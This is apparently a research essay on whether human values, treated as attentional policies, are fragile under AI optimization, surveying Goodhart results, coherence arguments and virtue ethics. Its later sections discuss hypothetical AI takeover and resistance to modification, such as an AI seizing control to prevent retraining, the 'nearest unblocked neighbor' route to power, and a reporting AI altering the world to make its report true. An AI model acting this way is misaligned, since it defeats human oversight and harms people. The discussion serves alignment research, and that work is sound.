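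Kwa and colleagues show how much it matters whether errors are independent of true value. Their example is a proxy that is correct on average at every level of true value, but has errors only in outcomes whose true value is between −1 and 1. When the proxy score needed to pass is high enough, almost all the outcomes that pass come from this group, because errors can lift them above better outcomes. They put the limit of expected true value at 0. It seems to be 1, since better outcomes within the group are still more likely to pass, but in either case true value stops growing.

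### Later extensions

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the tails are decisive. They distinguish a weak form of the law, where over-optimization is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that errors are independent of the goal.

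When goal and error both follow bell curves, with variances A and B and covariance C, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the expected goal among outcomes scoring above m is approximately

m × (A + C) / (A + B + 2C)

With A = 4, B = 1 and C = 0, this is 0.8m, so the goal keeps rising even though its correlation with the proxy among the selected outcomes falls to zero. They call this benign, and it is a direct exception to Carlsmith's third step. They assume that the goal varies more than the error does. Without that assumption, the formula can be negative. If A = 1, B = 4 and C = −1.5, the errors are large and tend to be highest where the goal is lowest, so selecting for the proxy lowers the goal.

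In their other case, the error has a heavy tail, and the largest errors occur where true value is close to its minimum. Expected true value then falls towards that minimum, which is worse than getting a random outcome. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the tail is somewhat lighter. The damage an imperfect proxy does therefore depends on what kinds of outcome it overrates, as well as on how heavy the tail of its error is.

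Giving a goal slightly the wrong weight can cause a large loss when an agent collects reward over time. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example with a terminal goal, which is what people want, and an instrumental goal, which is useful for getting there. Reaching the terminal goal earns a large reward, M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in a common state. If the proxy gives a reward of just M/20 for being at the instrumental goal, the agent gets a better average by staying there forever and never reaching the terminal goal.

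*Chasing the Tail* (2025) supports a different part of the extremal argument. Its main theorem implies that errors among the highest-value outputs do far more damage than errors among lower-value ones. When a proxy is inaccurate for the highest-value outputs, performance can look acceptable while the model stays close to the original and then collapse as it moves further away. This is a problem for learning values from examples, since the best outcomes probably have the fewest examples.

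*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) has the most pessimistic result. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical number of bits of information about the true reward. People would be better off with an agent that knew nothing about their preferences than with one whose proxy falls short of that. This comes closer than any other result here to deriving fragility from the complexity of value. But the paper also proves that, for any amount of information, some proxy improves on the present situation if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, which it calls "Goldilocks' Law."

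### What the results assume about values

None of these works discusses attentional policies, so any conclusion about them has to come from comparing assumptions.

| Result | Score | Scarce resources | Search | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manheim and Garrabrant, extremal case | One metric with a threshold | Not needed | Reaches unfamiliar states | Relationship fails outside the observed range |
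| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | One proxy utility | Needed | Continues to the proxy's maximum | Missing attribute |
| Kwa and colleagues | One reward | Not needed | Reaches extreme scores | Heavy tails, or dependence on true value |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi, harmful case | One metric with a threshold | Not needed | Threshold rises without limit | Heavy tail, with the largest errors where value is lowest |
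| *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* | Average reward over time | The agent's time | Finds the best long-run policy | Small reward for a means |
| *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* | Expected reward | Not stated as a condition | Very capable agent | Too little information |

The honest friend's habit of correcting false impressions is a rule for choosing within a situation, and following it doesn't involve scoring possible worlds. She could still fall under a row of the table, because some rows cover agents that don't maximize anything. Manheim and Garrabrant's regulator only rejects states that score below a threshold. Kwa and colleagues note that their version of this test could describe an agent that takes a random acceptable action. Changing "be as honest as possible" to "say only what is honest enough" therefore doesn't avoid the problem if the standard is extreme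 and there are enough options for some to meet it.

Scarce resources matter more, because the friend's attention is limited. While she watches for false impressions, she may miss that she is being unkind. However, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result requires a robot that always gains by taking more resources from whatever the proxy omits. Once no false impression remains, the friend's rule gives her no reason to take more from the rest of the conversation, let alone from the rest of the world.

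A rule about what to attend to could leave out something important as easily as an objective to maximize could. For example, a person who attends only to accuracy can still be cruel while being accurate.

The assumption of a wide search fails most clearly, since the friend is choosing among a few things she might say next. Her errors could still be large, but these theorems give no reason to expect that. How wide the search is depends on how the options arise. An AI that drafts a million replies and keeps the one that best fits its idea of honesty is searching widely, and if that idea is slightly wrong, the chosen reply may well fit it without being honest.

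## Values as ways of attending

Edelman's account also starts with how someone's options arise. Economists who infer preferences from choices take the options as given and look only at which one a person picks. Edelman counts forming the options as part of choosing. The colleague had a witty remark to make because she had been looking for one. Someone looking for a chance to be kind in the same conversation would have had different options.

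A policy, in this account, is something a person does regularly, or in a certain kind of situation, without weighing costs and benefits each time. *Two Things Oft Called Values*, an early draft from Values-Based Data Science & Design that Edelman has since replaced, gives taking out the trash on Tuesdays as an example of an ordinary policy and looking for kind words when giving feedback as an example of an attentional one. Nobody can watch for kindness, precision, humor and their own feelings all in one sentence, so attentional policies compete, and the ones a person actually follows show what they put first.

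An interviewer can check whether a person really has a policy. Someone who looks for chances to be vulnerable should be able to list a few recent ones, including some she didn't take. She should also know when the policy doesn't apply. Edelman, for example, says he doesn't try to be vulnerable when giving directions to a stranger, or with his dad. A person who merely admires vulnerability would probably find it hard to list such chances and exceptions.

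### Constitutive and instrumental judgments

People adopt attentional policies for different kinds of reasons. One is an instrumental judgment that the policy will cause benefits that outweigh its drawbacks. Another is a constitutive judgment that one thing is part of another. For example, someone may think that honesty is part of friendship, so that a friendship without it is impossible, or at least a lesser one.

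The same facts can support either judgment. The woman who opened up to her friend could have added up the benefits and concluded that honesty has good results, instead of taking those benefits as signs that honesty belongs in a good friendship.

Edelman thinks people make constitutive judgments partly because it saves effort. They decide once that two things belong together and then stop considering each case. They also don't need the nearly complete list of costs and benefits that an instrumental judgment requires, and they need to revise their judgment only if the overall pattern starts to look wrong. A habit of thought can be useful without the person thinking about its usefulness, so efficiency can count in favor of constitutive judgments, though it's a little odd to defend them with an instrumental reason.

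Edelman suggests telling the two kinds of policy apart by asking people about their reasons and about imaginary situations. His three cases are a driver who watches the road, an employee whose boss fires anyone who speaks imprecisely, and the honest friend. He doesn't apply every question to every case, but his descriptions make the answers fairly clear.

| Question | Watching the road | Careful speech at work | Honesty with friends |
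| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do her reasons point to one state of the world? | Yes, staying alive | Yes, keeping her job | No, they are diffuse, and she keeps finding more |
| Would she drop the policy if it made no difference to the benefits? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Would she gladly give the task to a clone, or automate it? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does she split her attention to check on a result? | Yes, whether the car is safe | Yes, whether her boss is satisfied | No |

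Edelman reports that the answers almost always agree, though he gives no data. But counterexamples are easy to think of. A jogger may have many unconnected reasons for jogging, such as sleep, mood and a healthy heart, and still happily let a clone do it for her. A father sitting up with a feverish child has one result in mind and checks on it constantly, but he might refuse to let a clone take his place. His watching seems to be both a means to the child's recovery and part of being a good father.

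The early Values-Based Data Science & Design draft discusses two other awkward cases. Brenda watches a bird while drinking her morning tea and suddenly feels that she and the bird share a great project. She finds this profoundly meaningful but has no idea how to repeat it, so she can't make a policy of it. Carla is so good at being vulnerable with friends that she never thinks about it. The draft concedes that neither woman has a value in its sense. It suggests that Brenda may learn to live out her experience, and that a survey would find other people who still have to attend to vulnerability. That may satisfy a designer surveying a whole population, but it seems wrong as a description of Carla, because it implies that she lost a value by getting good at it.

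### Definitions and a complete values card

Klingefjord and colleagues start from Charles Taylor's definition of values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Suppose you are choosing a restaurant where you can reconnect with a dear friend. You want it to be open and to allow intimacy. Only the second criterion is a value, because whether a restaurant is open has nothing to do with what you cherish. They then restrict values to sets of constitutive attentional policies, which means that criteria count as values only if the person considers attending to them part of living well.

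The word "merely" means that a criterion can be useful and still count, as in the case of the father and his feverish child. The whole that the policy belongs to has also broadened, from wholes such as a good friendship, a good team or the practice of science in 2021 to living well in general.

These definitions depend mainly on the distinction between instrumental and other criteria, which remains unsettled. Klingefjord and colleagues admit in a footnote that it is "a bit vague" and leave its defense for elsewhere. The early draft rejected the usual contrast between instrumental and intrinsic values because of doubts that anyone could separate the two systematically. It contrasted focused benefits with diffuse ones instead. In practice, the interview questions are the clearest guide to what counts as a value.

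The "Honest Exchange" card, slightly reworded, looks like this:

| Part of the card | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Summary | Notice how people could misread your words. Speak carefully and invite the other person's view. |
| Precise phrasings | These let both people discuss what the speaker really means. |
| Details | These fill in the picture and do the topic justice. |
| Opportunities | The speaker can admit where her knowledge or perspective runs out. |
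| Openings | The other person can contribute what they know and have experienced. |

The other two honesty cards direct attention to different things. "Epistemic Humility" is about evidence, doubts and the line between fact and speculation. "Embodied Authenticity" is largely about bodily sensations, such as a feeling of constriction when the speaker doesn't fully endorse her own words. Three honest people, each using a different card, could notice almost none of the same things in the same conversation. Klingefjord and colleagues treat two cards as the same value only if people following them would attend to exactly the same things, and by that standard there are a great many human values.

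### Taylor, Velleman and Murdoch

Taylor's idea of strong evaluation builds on Harry Frankfurt's point that people have desires about which desires to have. In *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, Meijer (2018) illustrates it with someone eating ice cream on a beach. She chose vanilla over strawberry because she felt like it, which is a weak evaluation. If she sees a child drowning, she judges that saving the child is worthier than enjoying the ice cream, and she wants to be a person who cares more about the child. This is a strong evaluation. Nothing would be wrong if she preferred strawberry tomorrow, but something would have gone wrong if she no longer cared about drowning people.

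Edelman's constitutive policies resemble Taylor's strong evaluations, but Taylor thinks the standards we use in strong evaluation are independent of our own desires and choices, and that we can judge our desires by them. Edelman claims only that honesty is part of good relationships "for this agent, at least".

The philosopher David Velleman, as Edelman and colleagues summarize him, holds that people come to recognize a consideration as a value when it proves beneficial across many standpoints and situations. Honesty, unlike most local preferences, tends to be useful to different people at different times. This account of where values come from fits the test about diffuse reasons, because a policy with many separate benefits doesn't depend on any one situation. But it also makes values look like very general tools, so someone who wants to say that honesty is more than useful still needs the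 constitutive judgment.

The philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch is especially associated with the idea that attention itself can be morally good or bad. She wrote that morality requires "a just and loving gaze directed on an individual reality", a requirement that merely staring at people wouldn't meet. Watzl uses her phrase in *The Ethics of Attention* to show that how we attend can matter as well as what we attend to.

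Watzl also gives the constitutive claim some independent support. A person who knows that others have helped her but never thinks about it isn't grateful. Attending to their help is part of being grateful, so we can evaluate the attention without asking what it leads to. He describes a case from the philosopher Lawrence Blum in which two people on the subway, John and Joan, are both aware of a woman carrying a heavy shopping bag. Her discomfort stands out to Joan but not to John. Blum thinks that John's failure to notice her discomfort is a defect in his character, and that what he and Joan go on to do doesn't fully explain the moral difference between them.

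Other examples in Watzl's paper are hard to capture on values cards. A teenager who has been reading Nietzsche might pay close attention to his parents' support and take it as evidence that they are weak. A card that listed "ways my parents have supported me" would fit both him and a grateful child, even though he attends to that support with contempt. Modesty is hard to write down as a list of things to look for because, on one view that Watzl finds convincing, modest people's own good qualities don't stand out to them.

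### McDowell on virtue and rules

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, gives the most developed philosophical argument that having a virtue means seeing situations in a certain way. A kind person, he says, behaves kindly when the situation requires it. She acts because she is aware of what the situation requires, not from blind instinct, as a lioness does when defending her cubs. If she also needed the prospect of a good reputation to act, she wouldn't be showing kindness. McDowell concludes that kindness is a reliable sensitivity to a certain sort of requirement.

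McDowell then argues that we can't separate a kind person's sensitivity to feelings from the sensitivities involved in the other virtues. Sometimes the important fact about a situation is that one person has a right to something, even though respecting that right will upset someone else. A person who noticed only feelings would get this wrong. If kindness never leads to wrong conduct, a kind person must be able to see when fairness matters more, so kindness includes the sensitivity that makes people fair. McDowell applies the same reasoning to all the virtues and concludes that virtue is "a single complex sensitivity" that we describe in different ways on different occasions.

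If McDowell is right, a four-line card for kindness leaves out most of what kindness is. Klingefjord and colleagues can accommodate some of this, because each card applies only in certain contexts and people can judge that one value balances two others. They could also reject McDowell's assumption that a virtue leads only to right conduct. Many people would say that a judge who lets off a guilty friend has acted wrongly out of kindness.

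McDowell also denies that a virtuous person always weighs reasons against each other. When a courageous person sees that she has to stay and help, the danger is silenced rather than outweighed, meaning that in that situation she doesn't see it as a reason to leave at all. In a utility function that is a weighted sum, by contrast, every consideration keeps its weight even when others outweigh it.

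McDowell's most important claim for the fragility argument is that nobody can reduce a mature moral outlook to rules. However carefully someone wrote down the rules of her own outlook, she would meet cases in which applying them mechanically seemed wrong to her. She needn't have changed her mind, because no formula had captured her view. Yudkowsky's argument requires only that human value have no short description, whereas McDowell thinks that even a long set of rules would fail to capture it. The premise that human value is complex is therefore at least as secure if values are ways of attending.

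McDowell's view is compatible with learning a moral outlook. Parents pass one on without a complete set of rules, and perhaps a machine could acquire one from examples. McDowell borrows a case from Wittgenstein in which a person told to keep adding 2 writes the series correctly up to 1,000 and then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. He uses it to attack the idea that understanding a rule is like having a mental mechanism that produces the right answers. The case should also worry anyone trying to teach a machine a moral outlook, because a system could match our judgments about kindness in every example we checked and still depart from them in later ones.

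### The objection from hunger

Many of the things people call their values are about how the world should be rather than how they want to live. In his 2021 draft, Edelman sets these aside as "social visions", which include ideas about what is right for everyone or what a nation should be like. He also sets aside political causes and standards that people push others to meet. He classes a policy of attending to inclusiveness as instrumental if someone follows it only to bring about a social change.

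A woman might support famine relief because she wants no one to starve. Her reasons all concern that one outcome. She would stop if hunger ended without her help, and she would be glad if a machine could do the work. She checks whether her donations are getting food to people, and we would think less of her if she didn't. Her policy fails every test for a way of attending, yet most people would say she is acting on one of her deepest values.

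Calling the policy instrumental doesn't remove the difficulty, because an instrumental policy has to serve some end. Here the end is that people eat, which she wants for its own sake. Edelman's tests classify her way of attending correctly but leave out that end.

The same gap appears in Edelman's example of Janet, who takes a job at Soulcrushingjobs.com because it is the only way she can feed her children. If she was looking for ways to take responsibility for her family, Edelman says, her choice expresses her values. If she was desperately trying to feed her children, he thinks it is "less about values, and more about a tough situation". He is right that Janet would prefer better options. But a mother who cares whether her children eat is not setting her values aside, and it would be strange if she cared more about being responsible than about whether they eat.

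In one of the interviews that Klingefjord and colleagues publish, a participant raises a similar objection. The participant, a Christian who opposed abortion, worked with the chatbot on a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their own religious beliefs. The participant accepted the card only for fellow Christians, believing that encouraging people to follow other religions would be encouraging a lie. The chatbot replied that the card was only about personal values, and the participant again agreed "only with fellow Christians". Klingefjord and colleagues present the interview as a success in getting from ideology to the value underneath. But the card left out part of what this person cared about, which was a belief about what everyone should worship.

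The best defense of the account begins with Andrew, another character in the early draft. He thinks dishonesty is undermining democracy, so he denounces lies and tries to set an example. Over time he finds that honesty improves his relationships and his mood, and saving democracy stops being a strong reason for him to be honest. The Values-Based Data Science & Design draft argues that even his campaign was meaningful to him because he was taking on the biggest problem he could see, which he might also have done in a cause unrelated to honesty. Similarly, the woman who supports famine relief may notice hunger where others don't, and may think her life would be worse if she stopped noticing. The format of a values card allows for this, since "Religious Adherence" itself lists consequences among the things to attend to.

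This is a plausible account of why the work is meaningful to her, but it doesn't capture what she wants. If everyone had enough to eat, there would be no hunger left for her to notice, and she would consider that a great improvement. Taylor's broader idea allows for this. According to Meijer, people can strongly evaluate goals as well as motives and ways of life, and Taylor argues that even utilitarians make a strong evaluation when they insist that everyone's happiness is important. It is Edelman and his colleagues, not Taylor, who restrict values to ways of attending.

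The attentional account is more convincing as an account of one kind of value. Edelman comes close to this view in 2021, when he says that people commonly use "values" to mean social visions, a sense his policies don't fit. Edelman and colleagues also include shared ideals among the things that AI and institutions should serve, and attentional policies are only one of the models they discuss. Another model defines well-being partly by what people are able to do and be, and having enough to eat would fit more naturally there. Klingefjord and colleagues claim more when they define values in general as sets of constitutive policies, and the hunger case is a good reason to reject that definition. The attentional account still covers a large part of human value, including much of how people want to treat friends, raise children and do their work.

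The outcome-form premise therefore holds for some of what people value. But a person can care about an outcome without having an outcome target. The woman wants no one to starve, and once everyone has enough to eat, this concern gives her nothing more to increase. An AI could turn the same concern into a target by trying to minimize the chance that anyone ever starves. It could always do a little more, so it would have a reason to take resources from everything else.

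## Acting from a value without maximizing it

The woman who supports famine relief wants a particular result, and she would switch to a better way of feeding people if someone found one. Caring about honesty usually works differently. Suppose the honest friend has agreed to dinner with relatives who always wear her down until she has told about five lies, and only a false excuse will get her out of it. If she wanted as few lies as possible, she would make the excuse, since it is one lie instead of five, but many people who care about honesty wouldn't make it.

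In *Consequentialism* (1991), the philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes promoting a value, which means bringing about as much of it as possible, from honouring it, which means acting in accordance with it yourself even if there ends up being less of it in the world. He would say that the false excuse promotes honesty and refusing to make it honours honesty. Similarly, a pacifist who refuses to fight in a war that would prevent two later wars honours peace but doesn't promote it. Pettit thinks we should promote every value, which is roughly what consequentialism says.

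T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that promoting some things is only a small part of valuing them. If someone betrayed a friend to make several new ones, or so that other people could have more friends, we wouldn't think this showed how much he valued friendship. Valuing friendship mostly means seeing reasons to be loyal to the friends you have and to care about what happens to them.

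In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson goes further and argues that we primarily value people and things, and care about states of the world because of them. A father wants his child to be well because he loves the child. Love, respect and admiration are different ways of valuing, and each calls for different behavior. Christine Swanton's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) also lists promoting as one of several ways of responding well to what matters, alongside honouring, loving, respecting and creating. On a view like Swanton's, the famine donor and the honest friend can both respond well, because hunger calls mainly for promoting relief and honesty mainly for honouring it.

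Edelman's tests for a constitutive policy seem to pick out something close to honouring. Someone who only promoted honesty would gladly leave being honest to a clone who was better at it.

### Rewriting a principle as a ranking

Consequentialists have a good reply to examples like the dinner. James Dreier, in *Structures of Normative Theories* (1993), and Douglas Portmore, in several later papers, argue that we can rewrite a principle about acts as a ranking of outcomes that recommends the same acts. This is called consequentializing, and it works by counting the act that the principle forbids as part of the outcome. If the friend makes the false excuse, the outcome includes her having lied today. If that lie ranks the outcome low enough, going to the dinner leads to the better outcome, so she is still maximizing when she goes.

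The ranking has to be relative to her, because her own lies must count for more than a stranger's. It also has to be relative to the time of the choice, because the five lies on Tuesday would be hers too. Portmore sees this as a way to keep the attractive idea that it can't be wrong to bring about the best available outcome, without recommending betrayals and convenient lies.

If every moral view counts as consequentialism, though, calling a view consequentialist doesn't distinguish it from any other. Campbell Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011) therefore gives a stricter definition. A consequentialist theory must use the same ranking for everyone, always leave at least one permissible option, and give verdicts across different choices that could all come from one ranking. Brown shows that each condition rules out some moral theories.

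Honesty, as the friend understands it, fails the condition that everyone use the same ranking. Suppose two outcomes differ only in that she tells one lie in the first and her brother tells five in the second. To avoid lying, she should accept the second if the choice is hers, and he should accept the first if the choice is his. No shared ranking can put each outcome above the other.

The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* (2026), an essay by Peli Grietzer, draws the line differently, in a way that is more useful for thinking about AI. It counts an agent as consequentialist if the value the agent gives to a complete history of the world hardly depends on whether the agent performs the act in question, with everything else held fixed. By this standard, the friend isn't a consequentialist even if her choices fit a ranking, because the ranking depends heavily on whether she lies. Grietzer accepts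 that an agent like her may still fit the formal definition of an expected-utility maximizer, but he thinks the utility function would look unnatural.

### Coherence arguments

Some AI safety researchers make the stronger claim that any sufficiently capable agent will behave as if it were maximizing a utility function. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each swap she likes. After three swaps, she has the fruit she started with and three cents less. Coherence arguments generalize from cases like this. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* describes them as claiming that if an agent departs from expected-utility theory, some other strategy never does worse than the agent's and sometimes definitely does better. Yudkowsky has relied on these arguments to predict what powerful AIs will be like.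 If he is right, an AI that honours its values without seeming to maximize anything either won't stay that way or is already behaving as a maximizer.

Shah objects that it is too easy to count as a maximizer in this sense. As AI Impacts explains in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, whatever an agent does, some utility function rates the resulting history above every other. A robot that only twitches maximizes a function that assigns 1 to the history with its exact twitches and 0 to all others. The robot is coherent, but nobody would expect it to acquire resources so that it could twitch more reliably. It has no goal in the sense that makes people worry about AI.

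The trick depends on scoring whole histories. Engineers who train AI by reinforcement learning often use a narrower kind of score called a Markov reward, which gives a number to each step based only on the current situation and the action taken. Abel and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. Suppose we want a robot on a grid to keep moving in the same direction, but don't mind which. If always going left and always going right both earn the maximum, then left and right must be equally good moves from every square. But then a robot that keeps switching between left and right also earns the maximum. A Markov reward can express this task if the robot's situation includes a record of which way it first went.

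A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Is there instrumental convergence for virtues*, makes a similar point about scores on states. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, some ways of acting don't maximize any such score except one that is the same for every state, which every way of acting maximizes. So for some natural kinds of score, we can't rewrite every pattern of choice as maximization. We can if we score complete histories, but those scores are so flexible that the rewriting doesn't help us predict anything.

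*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but holds that coherence and having goals are still connected in an important way. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence pushes agents toward having goals, even if it doesn't guarantee that they will have them.

The friend does seem open to a kind of exploitation. Suppose she would pay $10 to avoid telling a lie today. A blackmailer who knew this could charge her $10 every day for a week, $70 in total, even if one lie on Monday would have got rid of him. But her preferences are never circular, unlike in the fruit example. Each day she has a consistent ranking with that day's lie near the bottom, and the ranking changes from day to day.

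Carlsmith defends this kind of agent in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*. He says that someone who won't lie can be coherent at every moment while having a utility function that changes over time, and he points out that the coherence theorems don't mention time. He also thinks it matters how much such an agent would lose. People who want to succeed do better by working on their energy and charisma than by becoming immune to clever sequences of bets, and AIs may face as little pressure to become immune.

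Training is a better reason to expect maximizers than any theorem. If developers grade an AI on its results, training will remove habits that waste effort, and it may also remove scruples that get in the way. Carlsmith concedes that an AI that can't break the law will find it harder to make money for its owner, at least where it could break the law without being caught. He also concedes that people will want some AIs to pursue long-term results. He suggests that such an AI could pursue them because its instructions tell it to, much as a virtuous person might work hard to save children's lives because virtue requires it. Whether training produces this kind of AI or one that wants the results for their own sake is an empirical question.

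### Which lies does the score count?

Suppose we treat the friend's honesty as a score for her to maximize. Carlsmith warns that describing someone like her as minimizing lies gives bad predictions. Her actions under such a score would depend on which lies it includes.

| The score falls with | Does she make the false excuse? | What else would keep the score high? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every lie that anyone tells | Yes | Stopping other people from lying |
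| Every lie she tells in her life | Yes | Never speaking again |
| Every lie she tells on Tuesday | Yes | Arranging to be asleep on Tuesday |
| A lie in the act she is choosing now | No | Nothing |

The score for her whole life is an outcome target, though it may look like a fair description of someone who cares about her own honesty. It gives her a reason to control her future, and the surest way to tell no lies is to say nothing. Grietzer argues that an AI trying to maximize its transparency over its lifetime would similarly have a reason to remake the world by force, to prevent humans from later modifying it to be less transparent. He also imagines an AI that has to trade off good qualities, such as transparency and niceness, when it deals with humans, so it kills everyone and replaces them with beings that don't require such trade-offs.

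Scoring only Tuesday's honesty isn't enough, because she can still prepare for Tuesday beforehand. Only a score for her present act leaves her nothing to arrange, since the one way to make that act more honest is to choose an honest one. On Tuesday she will have a new score, and today's score gives her no reason to protect it.

Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion makes a related point with the example of a superintelligent child who wants to eat as much candy as possible in the next ten minutes and doesn't care what happens after that. Taking over the world's candy factories would waste the child's time. Scoring only the present act shortens the time horizon further, from ten minutes to zero.

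The trivial rewriting gives a score of 1 to every history in which the friend always acts as she would in fact choose to act, and 0 to every other history. Although this score covers her whole life, it gives her no reason to take control of her future, because if she stops speaking when she would ordinarily have spoken, the score is already 0. Maximizing the score reproduces her behavior exactly, including her lack of interest in minimizing lies.

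So the existence of a utility function that fits her doesn't make her values fragile. The danger comes when someone replaces that enormous, uninformative function with a short summary, such as "few lies", and has a powerful system maximize it. This can go wrong even when the summary sounds like a definition of the value. One LessWrong commenter describes a simple sort of honesty, in which an agent's only job is to copy a fact into a record. If you train the agent to minimize the difference between the fact and the record, it may change the fact to match the record. For example, an AI that reports how many boxes are in a warehouse could make an inaccurate report true by moving boxes.

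Carlsmith remarked in 2024 that value fragility applies only awkwardly to the non-consequentialist parts of a value system, because the idea is mainly about utility functions over histories of the world. Judging by the table, the fit seems awkward because the usual argument depends on a score that the agent can raise by changing the world, and the agent can't raise a score for the present act that way.

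But an agent that considers only the present act may not be safe. It has no reason to stay honest, so it might let someone retrain it to lie. It might also write a program that lies on its behalf, unless it counts that as lying. Indifference to future honesty would be a serious fault in a friend, but it may be useful in an AI. Carlsmith wants AIs to follow instructions in the same way, obeying an order now even if it leads to a shutdown that stops them from ever obeying another.

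A bigger problem is that the score covers only lying. If the AI also wants something that more power would help it get, it can look for a way to gain power without lying. Carlsmith calls this the problem of the "nearest unblocked neighbor". He thinks it is worst when an AI has very many ways to take over, and says that, on the classic argument, even an AI with ideal human scruples would find a suitably scrupulous way to do so. He hopes people can limit the AI's options as well as its motives. He also doubts that absolute prohibitions would work, and would give an AI's scruples a large but finite weight. The AI lies when enough is at stake if the weight is too small, and becomes too afraid of breaking the rule to be useful if it is too large.

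### Promoting honesty honestly

People who care about honesty usually take some interest in their future honesty and in other people's. It would be odd for an honest person to think only about her present act. She wouldn't avoid situations where she might be worn down into lying, or try to become better at resisting. Grietzer tries to explain how people can care about future honesty without treating it as a quantity to maximize. He answers that they promote honesty honestly, and he thinks much of what people value follows the same pattern, "promote x x-ingly".

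Grietzer's main example is mathematics. He draws on an essay by the mathematician Terence Tao, who says that good mathematics tends to lead to more good mathematics, of many different kinds. Grietzer concludes that good work and what it leads to belong to a single practice, and that a mathematician tries to influence the future of mathematics by doing excellent mathematics now. A consequentialist might instead see the quality Tao describes as just a means to future theorems. Grietzer contrasts the mathematician with scientists who care only about spreading the truth. If they were sure of their conclusions, they would have reason to use propaganda, bribes and fraud, and science would get worse at correcting their mistakes.

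This works only if people can usually promote the value by acting on it. Grietzer says that kindness can be a practice because there are nearly always very kind ways of making people kinder. He allows for exceptions. If a billionaire promised mathematics $100 billion on condition that a leading mathematician did some long division by hand, doing the long division would help mathematics more than anything else anyone could do, even though it would be very dull mathematics. Tuesday's dinner is a similar exception, because no honest excuse will work. In ordinary life, the friend could probably tell her relatives why she would rather not come.

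For the exceptions, Grietzer proposes a decision rule. The agent gives each act a score with two parts, one for how honest the act is and one for how much honesty to expect from the agent's later acts. Both parts have upper limits, and the limit on the future part is lower. In the example below, the present part runs from 0 to 10 and the future part from 0 to 3. The scores are invented, and the last option isn't Grietzer's.

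| Option | Honesty now | Future honesty | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go to the dinner | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Make a false excuse | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Make a true but slightly misleading excuse | 9 | 2.5 | 11.5 |
| Openly lock the relatives in their house | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

An agent following the rule won't tell the outright lie, however many later lies it would prevent, because the future part can never make up for losing all 10 points. It will give a slightly misleading excuse, as Grietzer intends, because he wants the agent to give up a little honesty now for a large gain later. But it would rather lock up the relatives, which involves no dishonesty. When several acts are equally honest, the choice between them depends on the future part, so the agent still has a small outcome target. The upper limit makes further gains less valuable but not worthless.

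Grietzer would presumably answer that he wants an agent to do everything carefully, kindly, respectfully, accountably and peacefully as well as honestly, and that locking people up violates most of these virtues. That seems right, but safety then depends on the list being complete. If it left out a virtue that forbids some harmful way of promoting the others, the rule would allow that harm.

Grietzer recognizes a similar problem about where a practice ends. An AI that promotes mathematics only by doing mathematics wouldn't threaten people into funding it. Opening a programming tool or searching for new papers looks like part of doing mathematics, but it's less clear what stops the AI from counting "harvests Earth for compute" as part of it too. He thinks the prospects of drawing this boundary are good, "but not simple". An AI marriage therapist on Mars might treat its clients perfectly and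 still take Earth's resources to treat them better. Grietzer relies on general virtues such as kindness and respect to prevent this.

He also argues that acting from a value in this way is more stable than maximizing it. If a government sets up a secret police force to protect democracy and pays it according to how many enemies it reports, the force may gradually take control of the government's aims. Officials who promote democracy democratically instead reinforce the habits they want to keep. He expects AI training to work similarly, with each success strengthening the behavior that produced it. That is plausible when honest behavior succeeds, but if dishonesty succeeds more often, training will presumably strengthen that instead.

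One reader of *The reasonable effectiveness of virtue*, the newsletter version of Grietzer's argument, likes the formula but doubts that it comes naturally to machines. If a machine's nature is to optimize, the reader argues, the formula becomes "optimize optimization optimally", which is empty. If machines have other excellences of their own, Grietzer needs to say what they are and why they would resemble human virtues. The reader also finds it inconsistent for Grietzer to warn against imposing outside standards on a practice and then impose human virtues on machines. That objection seems weaker, since developers have to train an AI to some standard, and human virtues are a reasonable place to start. The doubt about what is natural for machines is harder to answer without experiments.

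The LessWrong post *Is instrumental convergence a thing for virtue-driven AIs* asks whether AIs motivated by virtues would want to take over the world, as AIs with many different goals might. One commenter thinks they would, because power helps with almost anything. For example, an AI whose virtue was being an equal partner to others could gain a great deal of power and then enforce equality on everyone. Someone else replied that a virtuous AI would take the virtuous action without optimizing for virtue, and was asked how that was possible.

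The answer depends on which lies, or which failures of equality, the AI counts. An AI that asks whether it is treating someone as an equal right now can see that ruling over them would not be treating them as one, but an AI that wants the most equality over time may decide that ruling over them for a while is worth it. Calling both AIs virtuous hides this difference, and they might behave the same way until they have a chance to take power. *Aligning to Virtues* favors training AIs to have virtues, but acknowledges that virtues leave an AI more leeway in how it decides, which makes it harder to tell whether the training has worked.

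## What an error does to a way of attending

Developers who tried to train an AI to be honest the way the honest friend is would probably get her honesty slightly wrong. The results about proxies don't settle how bad that would be. It depends largely on the kind of error and on whether something makes the agent run into it more often than it would by chance.

### Kinds of attentional error

A way of attending can go wrong because a criterion is missing or badly worded, because the agent uses it in the wrong context, or because the agent gives it the wrong share of its attention. This classification is new to this report. The examples are invented, and all start from the "Honest Exchange" card that Klingefjord and colleagues published.

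| Error | Example | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing criterion | The card has no line about the limits of the speaker's knowledge. | She sounds surer than she should. |
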